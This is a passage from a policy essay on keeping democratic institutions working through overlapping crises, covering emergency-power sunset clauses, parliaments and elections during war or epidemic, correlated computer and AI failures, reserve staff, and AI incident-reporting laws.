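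Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 shows how renewal can become a formality. The House of Commons could vote every six months to end the act's temporary powers. Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras (2021), in *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020*, report that the first debate lasted 90 minutes and the second had 210 minutes for five motions. MPs could keep all the temporary powers or none, so anyone who voted against detaining infectious people also voted against longer sick pay. The government published its 68-page report three days before the second debate, and corrected an error about fingerprint and DNA records only after the debate. Ministers had dropped some of the most controversial powers before the vote, so the prospect of a debate may have done some good. Separate votes on each power and an earlier deadline for the report would have required only more parliamentary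 time.

A sunset clause is also weak if the executive can renew its own powers. In the United States, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

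*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless growing majorities of the legislature vote to renew them. The executive could act alone for two weeks at most. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80% for each one after that. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on oversight committees, so the government couldn't easily hide abuses from the legislators whose votes it needed. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe, 2004) criticised the plan for letting ordinary constitutional law give way in an emergency.

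South Africa has a simpler version of this rule, which requires a 60% vote for later extensions of an emergency. Ackerman pointed out that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. With a 70% threshold, it would have needed votes from outside the party.

Ackerman designed the plan for occasional terrorist attacks, which don't threaten a state's survival. It would work less well in a war combined with an epidemic. Suppose a parliament has 300 members, and 60 of them are ill, abroad or at the front. If 230 of the other 240 vote to continue the emergency, that is 96% of those present but only 77% of all members. Under an 80% rule that counts every seat, the emergency would lapse during the war. Counting only the members present would solve this, but it would give a government a reason to keep its opponents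 away.

After one emergency ends, Ackerman's plan keeps the majority needed to declare another one high, then lowers it in stages. This would have made it harder for Viktor Orbán to replace Hungary's pandemic emergency with one over the war in Ukraine, since his party held only about two thirds of the seats. But it would also hinder the response to a real second disaster. Canada's Emergencies Act suggests a better approach, because it has separate rules for natural disasters, threats to public order, international emergencies and war. If a law ties each power to one type of emergency, a government can't keep its quarantine powers just because a war continues.

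Governments can also avoid strict rules by using a different law. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. The government didn't use that act for Covid-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments elsewhere used ordinary decrees instead of declaring a state of emergency. Evidence on how strict the rules should be is mixed. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that permissive provisions also raised the risk of unlawful behaviour. It therefore seems safer to limit the powers themselves, whichever law a minister cites. For example, a judge should have to approve closing a newspaper or detaining a person for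 more than a few days.

### Courts, and AI in the hands of the state

Such a rule is useless if the courts are closed. Abiri and Guidi argue that judges reacted "incoherently and ineffectively" to lockdowns, partly because they had no recent precedents. Some courts did better, such as Germany's Constitutional Court, which in April 2020 took less than a week to rule that the city of Giessen had wrongly treated its lockdown rules as a ban on all demonstrations. Video hearings helped many courts stay open during the pandemic, but in October 2026 a power fault at a London data centre disrupted court video systems, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Courts could prepare for such failures at little cost by keeping a duty judge available to hear urgent cases in person or by telephone.

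The European Union's AI Act limits how governments can use AI against citizens. For example, it bans some forms of social scoring and allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused.

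The act doesn't cover AI that a state uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government at war could therefore try to describe surveillance of protesters as national security. A narrower exemption would cover weapons and foreign intelligence but not monitoring of a country's own residents. It might slow the search for a spy, which is a real drawback in wartime. Such limits are so new that there is little evidence yet on how well they hold in a crisis.

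### Keeping parliament and elections going

Parliaments adapted to Covid-19 in several ways. In Sweden, the parties agreed to send only 55 of the 349 members to vote, in proportion to each party's strength. This depended on trust, because any member could still have turned up. In Britain, MPs could join debates by video and, for a few weeks, vote remotely. Switzerland and Canada temporarily suspended some sittings. Chiru found that parliaments that were weak before the pandemic generally struggled more to scrutinise their governments, so a video link alone can't make a legislature independent. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* reports that governments in several countries were still sidelining parliament more than a year into the pandemic, long after the technical problems of meeting had been solved.

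Remote sittings protect members from a virus and make them harder to bomb, but they depend on a working network. In October 2025 the Scottish Parliament suspended a sitting when a Microsoft outage took down its voting system, according to Sözcü's *Dünya genelinde pek çok internet sitesi ve uygulamaya erişilemiyor*. A parliament preparing for overlapping shocks needs more than one way to meet and vote, such as a second building and roll-call votes by telephone. Germany's constitution lets a small joint committee of both chambers replace parliament if parliament can't convene while the country is under attack. The committee can't amend the constitution, which is a sensible limit because a few dozen people are easier to intimidate than several hundred.

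Countries can decide in advance when to postpone an election. In Germany, a parliamentary term that would expire during a "state of defence" is extended until six months after the state of defence ends. Poland's constitution forbids elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards. During the pandemic in 2020, this rule gave the Polish government a reason not to declare an emergency, because it wanted to hold the May presidential election on time, while its candidate was well ahead. The government tried to organise a postal vote within weeks but failed, and no polling stations opened on election day. The election was held in June and July instead.

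The Polish case suggests that the decision to postpone an election should be separate from the decision to declare an emergency. Ackerman tentatively suggested allowing a single delay of up to six months if 80% of legislators approve. This rule would protect the opposition from a self-serving delay, but six months would not have been long enough for Ukraine.

An epidemic alone rarely requires delaying an election. South Korea held a parliamentary election in April 2020 with temperature checks, disposable gloves and a separate voting time for people in quarantine. Turnout was 66%, the highest in a parliamentary election there since 1992. But South Korea had enough staff and a voter register that people trusted.

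Paper ballots let officials check a count without trusting the software. After the 2020 presidential election, workers in Georgia recounted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed the winner. Voters missing from the register would still need provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked each person's eligibility. If all 400,000 voters in the example used them, and each check took ten minutes, 500 clerks would need about 17 working days. The offline copy of the register would require far less work.

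### Computers that don't all fail together

Spare equipment helps only if it doesn't share the original fault. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, traffic moved from failing servers to healthy ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were not responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

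Using more than one operating system can limit how many of an office's computers fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It didn't affect Mac or Linux machines, according to NBC Chicago's *Widespread technology outage grounds flights, disrupts other services in Chicago area*, so an office with a few of those could have kept some work going.

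But buying systems from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, partly because some problems were hard for everyone. AI models seem to have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

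Variety also costs money and gives attackers more targets. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of failing seriously in a given year, independently of the others. A commission with one supplier has a 2% chance of losing the whole voter register. If it divides the districts equally between two suppliers, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.04%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 4%. Dividing the register helps if the commission can repair half of it before the vote, but makes things worse if losing half would invalidate the election anyway. If both suppliers hold a full copy, attackers can steal the voters' addresses from either one.

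Staged updates are cheaper. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the computers it crashed first, roughly 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. But staging makes everyone else wait longer for security fixes, which attackers may already be studying. An electoral commission could spread ordinary updates over a week and urgent ones over a few hours.

Manual fallbacks usually keep only part of a service running. CBS News' *Microsoft users around the world report widespread outages* reports that during the CrowdStrike failure, staff at Delhi airport wrote gate information on a whiteboard and German hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations. When American air traffic control failed in November 2026, about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. All landed safely, and some radio and radar channels kept working, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S.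 and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that the Transportation Secretary asked Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. A fallback that gets planes safely to the ground should cost much less than one that keeps every flight on schedule. Similarly, a fallback for an election has to let people vote, but it doesn't have to produce instant results.

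Staff also have to practise switching a system off. A commission could work without its AI for one day every three months, which would show whether anyone still knew the manual procedure. Stix and colleagues recommend another inexpensive precaution, giving an AI system only the permissions it needs. In the example, the system could propose any number of deletions but carry out no more than 500 a day without a clerk's approval. The faulty update would then have done little damage before someone noticed, even with most of the clerks in the army. However, updates would be slower for displaced families who really have moved.

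### Reserves that nobody has counted twice

In April 2020, so many poll workers in Milwaukee stayed home that the city opened five polling places instead of its usual 180. Members of the National Guard, a military reserve force, helped staff polling places across Wisconsin. Before the November election, a national campaign signed up more than 700,000 potential poll workers. Recruiting replacements in an epidemic is possible but takes months, and in a war the National Guard may be needed elsewhere.

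Overlapping shocks can also deplete a reserve that looks adequate for each shock alone. Suppose a county has 1,000 reserve poll workers, of whom 300 are also army reservists and another 200 are nurses. A war that calls up the reservists leaves 700, and an epidemic that keeps the nurses at work leaves 800, but both together leave only 500. The army, the hospitals and the electoral commission could discover this with a few days' work by comparing their lists. The EU has a reserve of private specialists who can help governments after a major cyberattack, but a worldwide failure could exhaust that too.

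An all-hazards plan starts from what an office might lose, such as half its staff or all its computers, whatever the cause. It is cheaper than a separate plan for every danger, and it covers combinations of dangers that nobody has thought of. But it can't replace specialist knowledge, such as how to protect a care home from a virus.

Exercises could test two crises at once for little more than the cost of testing one. Organisers could begin with an epidemic, then announce on the second day that the army has called up a third of the staff and that the voter register is wrong. They could measure how long two teams take to discover that they are relying on the same 40 clerks. There is little direct evidence that such exercises improve the response to a real crisis. Most of the lessons from Britain's Exercise Cygnus had still not been fully acted on four years later, which suggests that the follow-up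 matters more than the scenario.

### What the law requires

Current laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell the authorities what happened. These laws define an incident so differently that the faulty voter register might count as one in some places but not in others.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Would the register error count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Perhaps, as a violation of fundamental rights |
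| California | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury | Probably not, if nobody was hurt |
| UK | No specific duty for AI developers; any organisation that loses personal data | 72 hours for most data losses | Probably, under data protection law |

Suppliers of high-risk AI systems will also have to report serious incidents once the EU's rules for those systems take effect. A system that only maintains a voter register may not qualify as high-risk, because the AI Act's category for elections covers systems meant to influence how people vote. The EU's data protection rules are like Britain's, so an electoral commission that lost voter data would probably have to report the loss itself.

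The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. Stix and colleagues describe a Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely people are to lose control of AI, but an evaluation alone is not a response. In California, AI incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. This is useful in a compound crisis because the same office would see both problems, but it may not have enough staff to handle them at once.

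None of these reporting rules makes special arrangements for an AI incident during a war or an epidemic. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act covers both war and disease, and ministers could probably use it for a disastrous AI failure, but it has no provisions for when these emergencies coincide. The EU's AI Act anticipates emergencies in one respect, by letting authorities allow a high-risk system to be used for a limited time before it has passed the normal assessment, to protect public security or people's lives and health. This could get a useful medical system to hospitals quickly, but it also lets governments relax the checks when their staff are least able to notice a mistake. A rule suited to overlapping shocks would require someone to monitor any system approved this way, and would withdraw the approval if that person were no longer available.

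### General resilience or specific prevention?

Supporters of general resilience want governments to spend more on reserves, fallbacks and spare staff, which help with many shocks. Others would rather prevent particular disasters, because prevention can be very good value. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, and more hospital beds could not have achieved the same result. But the campaign's leaders had a vaccine and knew exactly what they were trying to eliminate, and people trying to prevent AI incidents have neither advantage.

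*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, argues that governments should concentrate on the worst hazards, but also use what those hazards have in common to strengthen resilience generally. From a list of 302 hazards, it identifies 10 that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and adds climate change and AI as processes that could make other hazards worse. It cautions that decentralised systems, though often more robust, may have more places where a local failure can begin.

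Whether to spend money on preventing one hazard or on reserve staff who can help in any shock depends on how much of the expected harm comes from that hazard. Suppose AI incidents account for 30% of the harm, and £100 million would halve their number. That would reduce total harm by 15%. If spending the same money on reserve staff would reduce the harm from every shock by 10%, prevention is the better use of it. Reserve staff would be the better use if AI incidents accounted for less than 20% of the harm.

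General resilience is most valuable against moderate shocks that overlap, and prevention is most valuable against a shock large enough to overwhelm a government by itself. In the earlier example, a government can cope with ten units of stress, but a war brings six and an AI incident brings five. One more unit of capacity would prevent every such overload, while halving the number of AI incidents would prevent only half of them. If the AI incident brought fifteen units instead, the extra unit of capacity would not prevent any overloads, but halving the number of incidents would still prevent half.

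To win the argument, supporters of resilience would need to show that the same reserve had helped with different shocks, including some that happened together, and that it had been maintained in the years between them. Britain's no-deal preparations are one encouraging case, but the two emergencies didn't happen at the same time. Supporters of prevention would need to show that their measures made AI incidents less frequent or less severe, and didn't just move them to less careful companies or countries. They can't do that yet because so few serious incidents are on record. Both sides also need to account for losses that don't appear in a budget, such as the delay to a useful medical system or the work that reserve staff would otherwise have done.

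Political incentives may lead governments to spend too little on preparing for overlapping shocks. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), estimated that a dollar spent on preparing for natural disasters in the United States prevented about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters rewarded presidents for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparing for one. The estimate covers storms and floods, so it can't be applied directly to AI incidents, but governments probably have a similarly weak incentive to prepare for those.

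Broad emergency powers are the measure most likely to damage the democratic institutions they are meant to protect, although they can look like the cheapest option because passing a law costs almost nothing. Lührmann and Rooney found that democratic decline is more common during emergencies. There is also no good evidence that stronger executive powers save lives in natural disasters, and a decree can't supply clerks who know how to repair a voter register. A narrower power could help, such as permission to move tax officials to the electoral commission for 60 days, with the opposition's consent and a public list of who was moved and where.
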